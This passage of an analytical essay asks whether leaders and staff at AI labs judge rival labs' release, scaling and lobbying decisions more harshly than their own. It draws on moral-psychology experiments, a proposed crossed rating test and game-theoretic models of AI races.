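# Double standards in how AI labs judge their own and their rivals' release, scaling and lobbying decisions

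## What would count as a double standard

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. Sam Altman, the chief executive of its rival OpenAI, discussed this in the April 21 episode of the podcast Core Memory, *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). He said that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that "fear-based marketing" is probably the most effective way to justify that (quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Nine days later Altman announced that OpenAI would start giving a cybersecurity model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "critical cyber defenders". His stated aim was to "rapidly help secure companies/infrastructure" (from a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI doubles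 down on cyber defense*).

Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a hacking-capable model to selected users, but Altman described Anthropic's decision as marketing and OpenAI's as a public service. He may have applied a double standard, or he may have seen a difference between the releases that justified describing them differently. The wider question is whether staff and leaders at the leading labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, excuse in their own lab what they condemn in a rival. Collecting pairs of seemingly inconsistent quotations will not answer it, because almost any such pair has several possible explanations.

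### The labs and their decisions

Five labs come up repeatedly in these disputes. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, and it became widely known in 2022 with its chatbot ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. He is its chief executive, and its models are called Claude. Musk, who had also broken with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and makes the chatbot Grok. So three of the five labs were founded by people who know each other well and in some cases parted badly.

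The other two belong to older technology companies. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London lab it had bought in 2014, with its own research group, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis runs it, and its main models are called Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, whose parameters it published so that anyone could download and run them.

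People praise or condemn these labs for three kinds of decision. Release decisions are about who may use a model, when, and with what safeguards. Scaling decisions are about whether to train a more capable model, buy more computing power or speed up AI research. Lobbying means trying to shape laws and regulation, whether through paid lobbyists, political donations, testimony or letters to legislators.

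People judging a release usually start with the system card, the document in which a lab reports how it tested a model and what it found. The card for Mythos Preview was 244 pages long, and according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not offering commercially. Rivals can learn a lot from a system card, but the lab writes it, so OpenAI's staff learn about Anthropic's models largely from Anthropic, and vice versa.

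A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers require which safeguards before it trains or releases a model. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in 2025. These policies help reveal double standards because a lab that publishes one commits itself to a criterion before it knows whose conduct will be judged. An employee can fairly judge a rival by her own lab's framework if she judges her own lab by it too.

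Restricted release means giving a model only to vetted users, or in stages, for fear of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the companies that first received Mythos Preview, including Apple, Microsoft and Google (a competitor), and mentions over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The next stage came in June 2026, when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described it as having "some safeguards". Anthropic kept the sibling model Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners, according to the release history in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

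Labs do not always restrict a model by their own choice. Later that month OpenAI limited a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the US government, at the government's request, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. This restriction is much weaker evidence of a lab's caution than the Mythos release, even though the two look the same from the outside.

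### Four things that resemble a double standard

A double standard is judging the same act by different criteria depending on who did it, when no relevant difference between the cases explains why. One test is to swap the names and keep everything else the same. If OpenAI had withheld Mythos and Anthropic had released GPT-5.5-Cyber, would Altman still have talked of fear-based marketing in the first case and helping defenders in the second?

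A double standard is closely related to hypocrisy, which Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, treat as making an unjustified exception of oneself. But an engineer who defends a release decision she had no part in makes an exception for her group, not herself, and can do so with a clear conscience. Selective outrage, as analysed by the philosopher Adam Piovarchy and the writer Scott Siskind, fits her case better. *A Modest Defense of Somewhat Selective Outrage* (2025) considers people who react much more harshly to one violation than to another that seems relevantly similar, without a reasonable justification. On this account, a person who mistakenly sees a difference between two cases is not automatically guilty, but the belief excuses her only if it has some reasonable basis.

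The simplest innocent explanation is that the acts differ, as they did in the opening example. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public and held back only a variant trained to refuse fewer security requests. It did not intend the variant to be significantly more capable, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether. Someone who dislikes concentrating powerful AI in few hands could criticise Anthropic's release and defend OpenAI's on the same principle.

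A motivated person can nearly always find some difference between two cases, so Piovarchy and Siskind ask whether the difference is big enough to justify the gap in reactions. Many Americans were outraged when the Syrian government killed people with chemical weapons in 2013, though it had already killed far more with conventional ones. Chemical weapons may well cause more pain, but hardly enough to outweigh the larger number of deaths. Piovarchy and Siskind also warn against reasons that people make up afterwards. Western audiences might blame thin news coverage for their muted reaction to terrorism in Turkey, compared with terrorism in France, but the coverage is thin partly because editors know their audience cares less. For the labs, a practical check is whether a speaker also mentions the supposedly decisive difference when it counts against his own company.

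Loyalty is a weak defence for judging one's own lab more leniently than its rivals. Piovarchy and Siskind think it is often reasonable to be angrier at one's own government than at a foreign one, partly because citizens know more about what happens at home and have more power to change it. Applied to a lab, these reasons would make staff harder on their employer than on its rivals.

Honest people can also reach different verdicts because they have different information. Suppose that Suzy is outraged when her company fires Jeff but indifferent when it fires Jess, because she has good but misleading evidence that Jess was stealing. Suzy is wrong about Jess, but Piovarchy and Siskind do not count her outrage as selective. Lab employees are often in Suzy's position. They have seen their own lab's internal tests and heard the arguments behind its decisions, but they know only what a rival has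 chosen to publish. Neowin noted that when Altman spoke about Mythos, outsiders still had no independent way to verify Anthropic's claims about it. If he thought the danger was exaggerated, it was natural for him to look for a commercial motive. But a person who fills every gap in her knowledge charitably for her own lab and uncharitably for the rival is applying a double standard to evidence rather than to conduct.

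Some statements are strategic and do not express the speaker's judgement. In another of Piovarchy and Siskind's examples, George denounces Al but not Ralph, who has behaved much the same, because he hopes that Al's voters will move to Ralph and that the split vote will let George win. Similarly, an executive who calls a rival reckless to win a customer or sway a regulator may privately consider the two labs equally careful. Such strategic speech may be a worse fault than bias, but it needs a different remedy. Setting the two cases side by side might lead a biased person to reconsider, but a strategic speaker has already made that comparison.

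Finally, conflicting statements are usually made at different times, and the speaker may have changed their mind in between. Someone who sincerely did so should also revise their earlier judgment of the rival, so a reader can look for a retraction. In Altman's case, the timing makes a change of mind unlikely. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that OpenAI had started its own vetting programme for security users in February and announced an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on April 14. OpenAI was already vetting users when Altman criticised Anthropic, so he had no need to change his mind between April 21 and April 30. The remaining explanations are a real difference between the cases, unequal information, strategy and a double standard, and his published words alone are not enough to decide between them.

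### Why public statements are weak evidence

An executive speaks to customers, investors, regulators, job applicants and his own staff, and he can benefit from a statement whether or not he believes it. Lawyers or press officers may have written it. Interviewers also ask a chief executive about a rival's controversial launch while it is news, but hardly ever ask him to judge his own company's comparable launch by the same standard. The researcher therefore ends up comparing an off-the-cuff remark about the rival with a prepared announcement about the executive's own company. What he says also may not match what the company's several thousand employees think.

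Philosophers have encountered the same difficulty in judging politicians. In a 2023 argument reported by Piovarchy and Siskind, O'Brien and Whelan say people should refrain from accusing politicians of hypocrisy, because outsiders are often badly placed to assess it and because the accusations discourage negotiation and compromise. Piovarchy and Siskind think critics should not make such accusations unless they have independent evidence of bad motives. They add that a community with limited means of enforcing its norms may do well to defend the firmly established ones first, even if this looks selective. This advice is about when to accuse someone, so it doesn't rule out measuring whether they apply a double standard.

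Anonymous ratings get closer to what a lab's employees believe than public statements do. Employees asked to score their own lab's release and a rival's on the same scale have little to gain from slanting their answers, and scoring both on the same day rules out a change of mind in between. But they may own shares in the company, doubt the promise of anonymity or have come to believe the company line through repetition. A public statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when Altman conceded on the podcast that some of the reasons for restricting AI were "real" and that there would be legitimate safety concerns.

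### The crossed test

Private ratings from one lab would still not be enough. If the staff of lab A score A's conduct above B's, they may be biased or they may simply be right. The crossed test deals with this by asking both sides. Staff of A and staff of B each rate the same kind of act by A and by B, and the researcher computes

mutual favouritism = [(A rates A − A rates B) − (B rates A − B rates B)] / 2

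Take a hypothetical case with ratings from 0 (reckless) to 10 (responsible).

| | Rating of A's act | Rating of B's act | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Staff of B | 6 | 7 | −1 |

Favouritism can exist alongside a real difference between labs. A's staff rate their own lab 4 points ahead of B, and B's staff rate A 1 point behind. The two leads differ by 5 points, and half of that, 2.5 points, is the mutual favouritism. The pooled view, which weights each staff equally, still puts A ahead by (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5 points.

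The subtraction works because a real difference that both staffs see and weigh alike enters both leads equally and drops out. So does general strictness: if B's staff took a point off every score, nothing would change. (If they merely used a wider stretch of the scale than A's staff, the result would shift, and the researcher would have to correct for it.)

The number does not show which side is biased. Let *d* be A's true lead, if there is such a thing. A's staff then favour their own lab by 4 − *d* points, and B's staff favour theirs by *d* + 1. These add up to 5 whatever *d* is.

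| A's true lead | Bias of A's staff | Bias of B's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 |

Each row fits the same four ratings. The pooled lead of 1.5 points is the true lead only if both staffs are equally biased, and the ratings can't show whether they are. Locating the bias requires outside evidence, such as independent measurements of what the two labs did. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because both staffs could have overrated A by the same amount.

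A positive score doesn't prove a double standard either. If people who prize caution join A and people who prize broad access join B, each staff can apply its own criterion consistently to both labs and still prefer its own lab. Unequal information can produce the same result. A researcher can remove much of this ambiguity by writing one description of a release and putting A's name on it for a random half of the raters and B's name on it for the rest. If A's staff score the release higher under A's name, and B's staff score it higher under B's, the name has affected their scores, though some raters may be using it to infer facts the description omits.

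## Why groups may excuse themselves and condemn rivals, and what that does to a race

An experiment with swapped names can show that a lab's name changes the scores its staff give, but it can't show how. Psychologists have described several ways this can happen. People may explain the same act differently depending on who did it, compare it with a different alternative, or judge it by a different principle. They need not be lying, and they can usually give reasons for both verdicts.

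### Character and circumstances

In 1979 the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew described what he called the "ultimate attribution error". Psychologists already knew that observers tend to attribute a person's behaviour to his character even when his situation fully explains it. Pettigrew thought that this tendency depends on whether the person belongs to the observer's own group. *Ethics Versus Success?*, a paper on unethical leadership in the 2016 US election, summarises his theory as saying that people attribute their own group's successes and the other group's failures to inner qualities, and their own group's failures and the other group's successes to outside causes. When the acts are morally good or bad, a plainer name for this is group-serving attribution.

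Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, each cut their safety testing from six weeks to two and then release a model that helps some users commit fraud. An Alder engineer remembers that an outside tester had dropped out, a computing contract was about to expire, and her team fixed the fault within days. She knows only the headline about Birch, and she concludes that Birch doesn't take safety seriously.

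Later Birch holds back a model for two months to test it. This conflicts with her opinion of Birch, but Pettigrew listed four ways people explain away a rival group's good conduct, and any of them would let her keep that opinion. She can treat the manager responsible as an exception. She can credit luck or a special advantage, such as a rich parent company that can afford the delay. She can say that Birch was trying unusually hard to repair its reputation, or that a regulator forced the delay.

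How people explain an act affects how much they blame the person who did it. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes a study of reactions to a husband who assaulted his wife. People blamed him more when she had not been verbally aggressive beforehand, presumably because they then had only his character to explain the attack. Similarly, the Alder engineer knows of no circumstances that could explain Birch's shortened testing, partly because Birch has not published any.

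According to *Ethics Versus Success?*, people also tend to assume that a group's decision reflects its members' attitudes, and to overlook the group's rules for making decisions. If Birch's chief executive approved the release over the objections of half the safety team, an outsider who blames "the people at Birch" is condemning some who also opposed the release.

Explaining conduct by character is often reasonable. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* notes that behaviour supports such explanations when it is consistent over time, appears in different situations and goes against social or occupational conventions. If Birch had cut its testing before five releases in a row, in both easy and hard months, the engineer would have good evidence about Birch's character. She would be applying a double standard only if she would explain the same record at Alder by different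 circumstances each time.

Pettigrew had little evidence when he proposed the theory. Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies in 1990 and found limited support for it, though the parts they did support included the tendency to explain good and bad acts in ways that favour one's own group.

### What would have happened otherwise

People also judge an act by comparing it with counterfactuals, which are imagined alternatives to what happened. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, argue that counterfactuals are even more useful than facts to someone who already prefers a verdict, because they take only imagination to produce, nobody can rerun history to refute them, and they far outnumber facts.

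A person's verdict depends partly on which alternative to reality they imagine. Asked how the COVID-19 situation under Joe Biden would have differed if Donald Trump had won in 2020, Republicans tended to say it would have been "a whole lot better" and Democrats "a whole lot worse". The verdict also depends on whether the person then dwells on how close the alternative came to happening or on how much it differs from reality.

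| | Dwelling on how nearly it happened | Dwelling on the difference from reality |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining something better | Excuse | Condemn |
| Imagining something worse | Condemn | Excuse |

Effron and colleagues report that imagining alternatives to what happened can make people judge an act more or less harshly. People judged a lie less harshly after imagining how it could have been true, especially if it suited their politics. They blamed someone more for negligence when they thought about how he could have been more careful. They thought less of a boy who declined to cheat on a test if they believed he knew about a hidden camera, apparently because they imagined him cheating without it. Americans felt less outrage at US soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners after considering whether Saddam Hussein would have done worse.

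In another invented case, Alder and Birch each release a model that gives a few users dangerous chemistry advice before the lab can patch it. Alder's staff say that they had booked one more test and would have caught the problem given another week, and that a less careful lab would have launched with no filter at all. They say that Birch could easily have waited, and that only luck kept anyone from being poisoned. All four statements could be true of both releases, but Alder's staff apply a double standard by thinking of the excuses only for Alder and the criticisms only for Birch.

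Finally, people decide how much an imagined event should count. Some Trump and Biden supporters agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly happened under Biden, but the Trump supporters blamed him more for it. So staff at two labs could agree on how close a release came to disaster and still disagree about how bad the release was.

Accusations of double standards can also rest on imagined events. When pundits criticised Barack Obama for saluting marines with a coffee cup in his hand, his supporters thought the same pundits would have spared Trump, while Trump's supporters thought they would have criticised him too. Once prompted to imagine this, Obama's supporters condemned the pundits as hypocrites for leniency that was only imagined. Asking what Altman would have said if OpenAI had withheld Mythos invites the same mistake, because his critics and admirers can each supply the answer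 they prefer. A test for double standards therefore needs recorded statements about comparable acts, or an experiment.

Much of this evidence comes from American partisans, whose loyalties may be stronger than an engineer's loyalty to a recent employer. Effron and colleagues also stress that counterfactual thinking helps people learn from mistakes and work out causes. They suggest deliberately imagining both better and worse alternatives before judging. Lab staff who followed this advice would do so for a rival's release as well as their own.

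### Rules for one side, consequences for the other

Most people accept two kinds of moral principle that sometimes conflict. On a consequentialist view, an act is right if it brings about the best results. On a deontological view, some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing an innocent person, are wrong even when the results are better. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) found that people move between the two depending on whom the act harms.

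In one experiment, 88 students read about someone who throws a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half the students, the victim was Tyrone Payton and the 100 belonged to the New York Philharmonic. For the rest, he was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberal students were more willing to accept the killing, and the general principle behind it, when the victim was Chip, whose name suggested he was white. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. In a later experiment on the Iraq war, conservatives shifted instead. They were more willing to accept civilian deaths for a greater good when an American attack killed Iraqis than when an Iraqi attack killed Americans.

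The samples in Uhlmann and colleagues' studies were small, and in four of the five studies chance alone would produce the key result about three to five times in a hundred. But the two experiments on opposite political sides make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to liberals or to conservatives.

In a third invented case, Alder and Birch each promise not to train a larger model until outside testers approve their safeguards, and both break the promise. An Alder manager defends her lab by saying that the new model helped hospitals find security flaws and that nobody came to harm. She says Birch was wrong simply because it broke its promise. Judging by results and judging by promises kept are both respectable principles, so neither statement sounds biased by itself.

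Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* draws a similar contrast for AI strategy. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing powerful AI too fast or too recklessly. In the "competition" frame, who develops it matters most. A sensible person can give weight to both. But someone who thinks about competition when her own lab trains a bigger model, and about caution when a rival does, will approve of her lab's decision and disapprove of the rival's whatever the facts are.

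People seem to want to be consistent. When Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both trolley stories in turn, 24 answered the two identically, and the correlation between first and second answers was 0.98. Every student also said that race should not matter. But the bias remained. Liberals who started with the story about Tyrone rejected the sacrifice in both stories, while those who started with Chip were more accepting of it in both. Their sympathies had influenced their first answer, and they then stuck to it.

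This is a problem for the crossed test, because someone who has just scored a rival's release may adjust her score for her own lab to match. The survey would then understate the favouritism she shows when she judges one lab at a time. The experiment with swapped names avoids this, because each rater sees only one name. The problem may be smaller with real releases, which differ in many ways, so raters can more easily justify unequal scores.

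### The worse-rival argument

The worse-rival argument is that one's own lab should press ahead because a less responsible lab would otherwise lead. People who make it imagine something worse than reality and focus on the difference, as the Americans who thought about Saddam Hussein did. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this argument "benevolent preemption" and names Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have made it.

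An argument that sounds like an excuse can still be correct. Suppose a tired woman takes the car keys from a drunk friend and drives home herself because he would drive worse. If she is right about him, she should drive. Likewise, if a less careful lab would otherwise lead and do more harm than one's own lab does by pressing ahead, pressing ahead is the better choice.

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Say Alder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it presses ahead, including the danger it adds by making everyone hurry. If Alder holds back and Birch takes the lead, the chance is 20%. If Alder holds back and Birch slows down too, it is 4%. With *q* as the chance that Birch keeps going, holding back carries a risk of

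20*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 16*q* per cent.

This exceeds 10% when *q* is above 0.375, so Alder needs to be only moderately sure that Birch won't slow down. But if Alder has judged Birch too harshly, and the risk with Birch in the lead is really 12%, *q* has to be above 0.75. An unfair view of a rival can make a weak case for racing look strong.

Sources disagree about how likely a rival is to keep racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas). It argues that no country is certain to race, and that rivals are substantially less likely to race if one refrains. It adds that a country can deter a racing opponent or cooperate with it instead of racing. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, takes the opposite view of companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI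 safer*, he says that too many of them have no wish to slow down, and that they would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal because it would improve their chances of winning. Both views could be right, since governments have ways of restraining an opponent that companies lack.

A player's best choice can depend almost entirely on what it expects its rival to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each develop AI safely or unsafely, and an unsafe player loses everything with probability *p*. These are one player's average payoffs if neither player switches between safe and unsafe development.

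| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player is unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is below about 0.52, being unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and if *p* is above about 0.92, being safe is better. In between, a player does best by doing what the rival does. At *p* = 0.7, the bottom row becomes 36.5 and 20.4, and a player does better to be safe if it thinks the rival is at least 40% likely to be safe too. If two players would both have been safe, but each thinks the other is only 30% likely to be, both will be unsafe and get 20.4 instead of 59. In the experiment, as the title indicates, players behaved less safely when they had fallen behind.

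A lab may have good reason to think it is safer than a rival. It can compare published test results, incidents and safety frameworks, and it may have hired people who have seen the rival from inside. But at most one lab can be the safest. Suppose four labs each put 60% on being the safest of the four. On average, they overstate their position by at least 35 percentage points. If one of them is the safest, it was underconfident by 40 points and the other three were each overconfident by 60, which averages to 35 ((3 × 60 − 40) / 4). If two tie for first place, none is the safest and the average overstatement is 60 points.

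The labs could object that they mean different things by "safest". One might be thinking of the theft of its models and another of losing control of them, and both could be right by their own measure. They might also argue that they have private information, since each has seen only its own internal tests. That defence weakens once a lab learns that three rivals are just as confident on the same kind of evidence, which gives it a reason to be less confident.

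A stronger objection is that a lab doesn't have to be the safest for the worse-rival argument to hold. It only has to be safer than whichever lab would take its place, and up to three of the four labs can truthfully point to a worse one. So a lab that relies on the argument should say which rival it means and why that rival would benefit if the lab held back. If Alder and Birch each name the other, and each is 60% sure that it is the safer of the two, they overstate their chances by at least 10 points on average, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

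The argument can also count against the lab that uses it. If Alder should press ahead because it is safer than Birch, then Birch should let Alder lead. A person who accepts the reasoning only when it favors her own lab is applying a double standard, even if she could defend each of her factual beliefs.

Tan works out how much a belief in one's own superior safety adds to the pressure to deploy first. In his model two players race for an AI that gives the winner everything, and a catastrophe costs both of them the same amount, *D*. The prize is worth *V*, deploying costs *I*, and *π* is the probability that the AI is safe. If both players are equally safe, the one that waits suffers the rival's catastrophe just as it would have suffered its own. *D* therefore drops out of the comparison, and a player gains by going first once *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. If a player thinks its own AI is safer, its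 gain from going first becomes

*π*(own) × *V* − *I* + *D* × [*π*(own) − *π*(rival)].

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With a deployment cost of 10 and a safety of 0.8 for both players, a player gains by going first once the prize exceeds 12.5. If the player instead believes its rival's safety is 0.75, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the premium is 5 and the threshold drops to 6.25. If the loss would be 200, the threshold is zero, and the player would rather deploy a worthless AI than let its rival go first.

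So the more a player fears catastrophe, the more a small error about its rival makes it hurry. If the player thinks its rival is safer, the premium is negative and the same fear slows it down. But Tan's result depends on taking the opponent's acceleration as given. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of going first.

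### Enmity in a two-team race

A lab can also respond to a rival by cutting its own precautions, and it may do so even when it is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

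A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety below *s* − *Δ*. The runner-up compares two payoffs:

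- Staying behind gives it *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value it puts on that.
- Overtaking by a hair gives it almost *s* − *Δ*, the chance that its own, hastier AI works.

Overtaking pays when *s* − *Δ* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* × *e* > *Δ*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up past it, so it chooses

*s* = *Δ* / *e*, or 1 if *Δ* / *e* is greater than 1.

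With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The runner-up would get 0.3 by staying behind and no more than 0.3 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If enmity rose to 0.8 and the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the runner-up would get only 0.1 by staying behind and nearly 0.3 by overtaking. The leader would have to cut its safety to 0.25 to stay in front, raising the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%, though neither team's skill has changed.

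Those figures are for one particular lead. If the two capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formula for known capabilities is about 35% with an enmity of 0.4 and 59% with an enmity of 0.8.

Enmity is a preference and may be well founded. For example, a team might fear a rival's success because the rival would give its AI to a dictator. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss where enmity comes from or whether a rival deserves it. Treating an unfairly low view of a rival as added enmity is an interpretation of their model, though the algebra supports it.

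If the runner-up wrongly thinks that the leader would misuse even a working AI, its enmity is higher by definition. It might instead wrongly doubt the leader's precautions, but not its own. Suppose it correctly judges how much the leader's precautions slow the leader down, but believes they are only a fraction *b* as effective as they really are. Staying behind then seems to be worth *b* × *s*(1 − *e*), so the runner-up behaves exactly like a team with an enmity of 1 − *b*(1 − *e*). With a true enmity of 0.4 and a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

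| How well the runner-up thinks the leader's precautions work | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As well as they do | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% as well | 0.52 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Half as well | 0.70 | 0.29 | 71% |
| A third as well | 0.80 | 0.25 | 75% |

The table assumes that the leader knows how little the runner-up trusts it. If the leader didn't know and kept its safety at 0.5, it would lose to a runner-up with a safety of just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be about 70%.

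Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enters this derivation, because the leader prefers winning in any case. On this reading, contempt does damage when a trailing lab feels it towards the leader. The leader's low opinion of its pursuers may be just as unfair, but it has no effect in this version of the race.

### How far the race model carries over

The teams in the model race once, and the highest score always wins. Real labs release a series of AI systems and can respond to each other's restraint or haste. Newer models include some of these features. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race perpetually if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough.

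The newer work also differs on the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the two-team case above, this ignorance would cut the average chance of disaster from 35% to zero at an enmity of 0.4, and from 59% to 37.5% at 0.8. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a moderate pace. The first result is about how careful to be in a single race and the second is about how fast to go in a continuing one, so it isn't obvious that labs would be safer if they knew less about each other.

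*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model treats disaster as equally bad for every team. That assumption fits human extinction better than it fits a massive data leak, which would mostly hurt the lab responsible and so give it its own reason to be careful. The model also treats every gain in safety as slowing a team by the same amount. Some safety work does slow a lab down, but some, such as making an AI model follow instructions reliably, also improves the product, so a lab has no reason to cut it to keep its lead.

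The model also treats each team as a single agent with one level of enmity, whereas a lab's chief executive may despise a rival where many of the lab's engineers have friends. Nobody has measured a real lab's lead or enmity on the model's scales. The model's assumptions imply that more enmity in the runner-up means less safety in the leader, but the percentages are not forecasts for any actual lab.

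## Experiments in which the same conduct comes from one's own side or the other

Hewstone's review supported some parts of Pettigrew's theory, including group-serving attribution. Schruijer, Blanz and colleagues, in *The group-serving bias in evaluating and explaining harmful behavior*, looked for this tendency among members of the Italian Communist Party. The members judged a harmful act in which the perpetrator and the victim were each either a party member or an outsider. They saw perpetrators from outside the party as more aggressive than fellow members and as acting more intentionally.

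Loyalty may not be the whole explanation. A Communist who had often met hostility from outsiders had some reason to expect more. Psychologists can rule out the effect of past experience by inventing groups that have no history.

### Groups invented for the experiment

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno published an influential experiment of this kind in 2007. According to Northeastern University's announcement of the results (2007), each participant had to divide two tasks, one easy and enjoyable and the other difficult and tedious, between himself and a stranger. The easy task was a short survey and a photo game that took ten minutes in all (Jones, 2011). Participants could let a random procedure decide or make the choice themselves, and about 88% gave themselves the easy task.

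Valdesolo and DeSteno asked some people how fairly they had acted in making a selfish choice, and asked others to judge a stranger who had made the same choice. Some of the judges believed they shared a trivial characteristic with the stranger, some believed they did not, and the rest knew nothing about him. People judged their own selfish choice much more mildly than that of a stranger they knew nothing about, and they were just as mild towards a stranger who shared the trivial characteristic.

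Psychologists call this intergroup moral hypocrisy, which means rating a transgression as fairer when a member of one's own group commits it than when an outsider does. But the study had only 76 participants, or 19 per condition if divided evenly among the four, so a few unusual answers could have made a large difference.

In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes the procedure. Participants estimated how many dots were on a screen, and the researchers labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators" at random. Four people at a time, with both labels represented, discussed their new groups in an online chat room and then reported how much they valued belonging to their own. Finally, either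 the participant or someone else assigned the tasks, an eight-minute picture puzzle and 20 minutes of difficult logic problems.

The original result did not replicate. Apart from the altruists who had taken the hard task themselves, participants generally thought that they, in-group members and out-group members had all acted equally fairly. Only those who identified strongly with their new group favoured its members.

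In a second experiment, 606 people, about half Democrats and half Republicans, made and judged the same choice, but now knew each other's party. They rated the selfish choice as less fair when a member of the other party made it, although handing out puzzles has nothing to do with politics. Strong partisans did not differ significantly from weak ones.

FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "failed". The 2007 finding about trivial groups did fail to replicate, but the entry leaves out the political result. When Robertson and colleagues pooled their two experiments, participants generally rated in-group members as having acted more fairly.

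People can also come to identify with someone by doing things together. Chvaja, Kundt and Lang (2020), in *The Effects of Synchrony on Group Moral Hypocrisy*, had 129 Czech students perform simple hand movements. Some moved in time with a partner on a video link, some had a partner who kept making mistakes, and some moved alone. The students then watched the partner use a randomiser, which assigned him a 40-minute task, but he took the ten-minute task and left the long one to another student. Those who had moved in time with him judged him less harshly than the others, apparently because they felt more united with him. Months of work on the same AI model might have a stronger effect than two short rounds of hand movements, though nobody has tested this.

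### Excusing one's own side or condemning the other

Robertson and colleagues suggest that people favour their own side when little is at stake between the groups, and turn against the other side when the two compete for something only one can have, such as political power, or disagree about morality. AI labs compete for customers, researchers and computing chips, and they accuse each other of endangering the public. Their market is growing, so one lab's gain is not always another's loss, but they still look more like political parties than overestimators and underestimators.

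Other research also finds that hostility depends on the kind of rivalry. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) gave sports fans and supporters of political parties money that they could keep, use to help their own group or use against the other group. Whether people acted out of hostility depended on how much enmity there was between the groups, whether their conflict was about morality, and whether acting against the rivals meant taking something from them or only denying them a benefit.

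The same gap in ratings can come from excusing one's own side or from condemning the other. Suppose staff at the invented lab Alder rate three equally careful releases that each deserve a 6: one by Alder, one by its competitor Birch and one by a lab they have no stake in.

| | Alder's release | Uninvolved lab's release | Birch's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff excuse their own lab | 8 | 6 | 6 |
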